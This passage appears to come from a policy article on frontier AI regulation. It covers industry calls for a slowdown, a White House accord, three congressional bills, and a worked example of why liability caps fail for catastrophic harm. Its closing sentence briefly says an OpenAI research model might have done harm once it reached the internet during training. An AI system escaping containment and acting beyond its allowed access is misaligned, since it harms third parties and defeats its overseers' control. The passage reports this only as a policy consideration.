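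The companies' leaders seem to accept that no company can slow down for long on its own. In August, when OpenAI described its first pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

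On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger, especially by finding flaws that a company's own tests missed.

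### Liability and approval before release

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast AI improves.

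Liability would make developers pay for harm that now falls on others. It works best for moderate harm that people can trace to a particular agent. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer has $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The developer would still have a reason to release the agent early if doing so would earn it $2 billion.

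Approval before release doesn't depend on what a developer can pay, and it would stop a careless company from gaining time by skipping the checks. But the regulator, like a buyer, would have to find a flaw that may not appear in any test. Approval would also come too late for agents that do harm during training, as OpenAI's research model might have done once it reached the internet.
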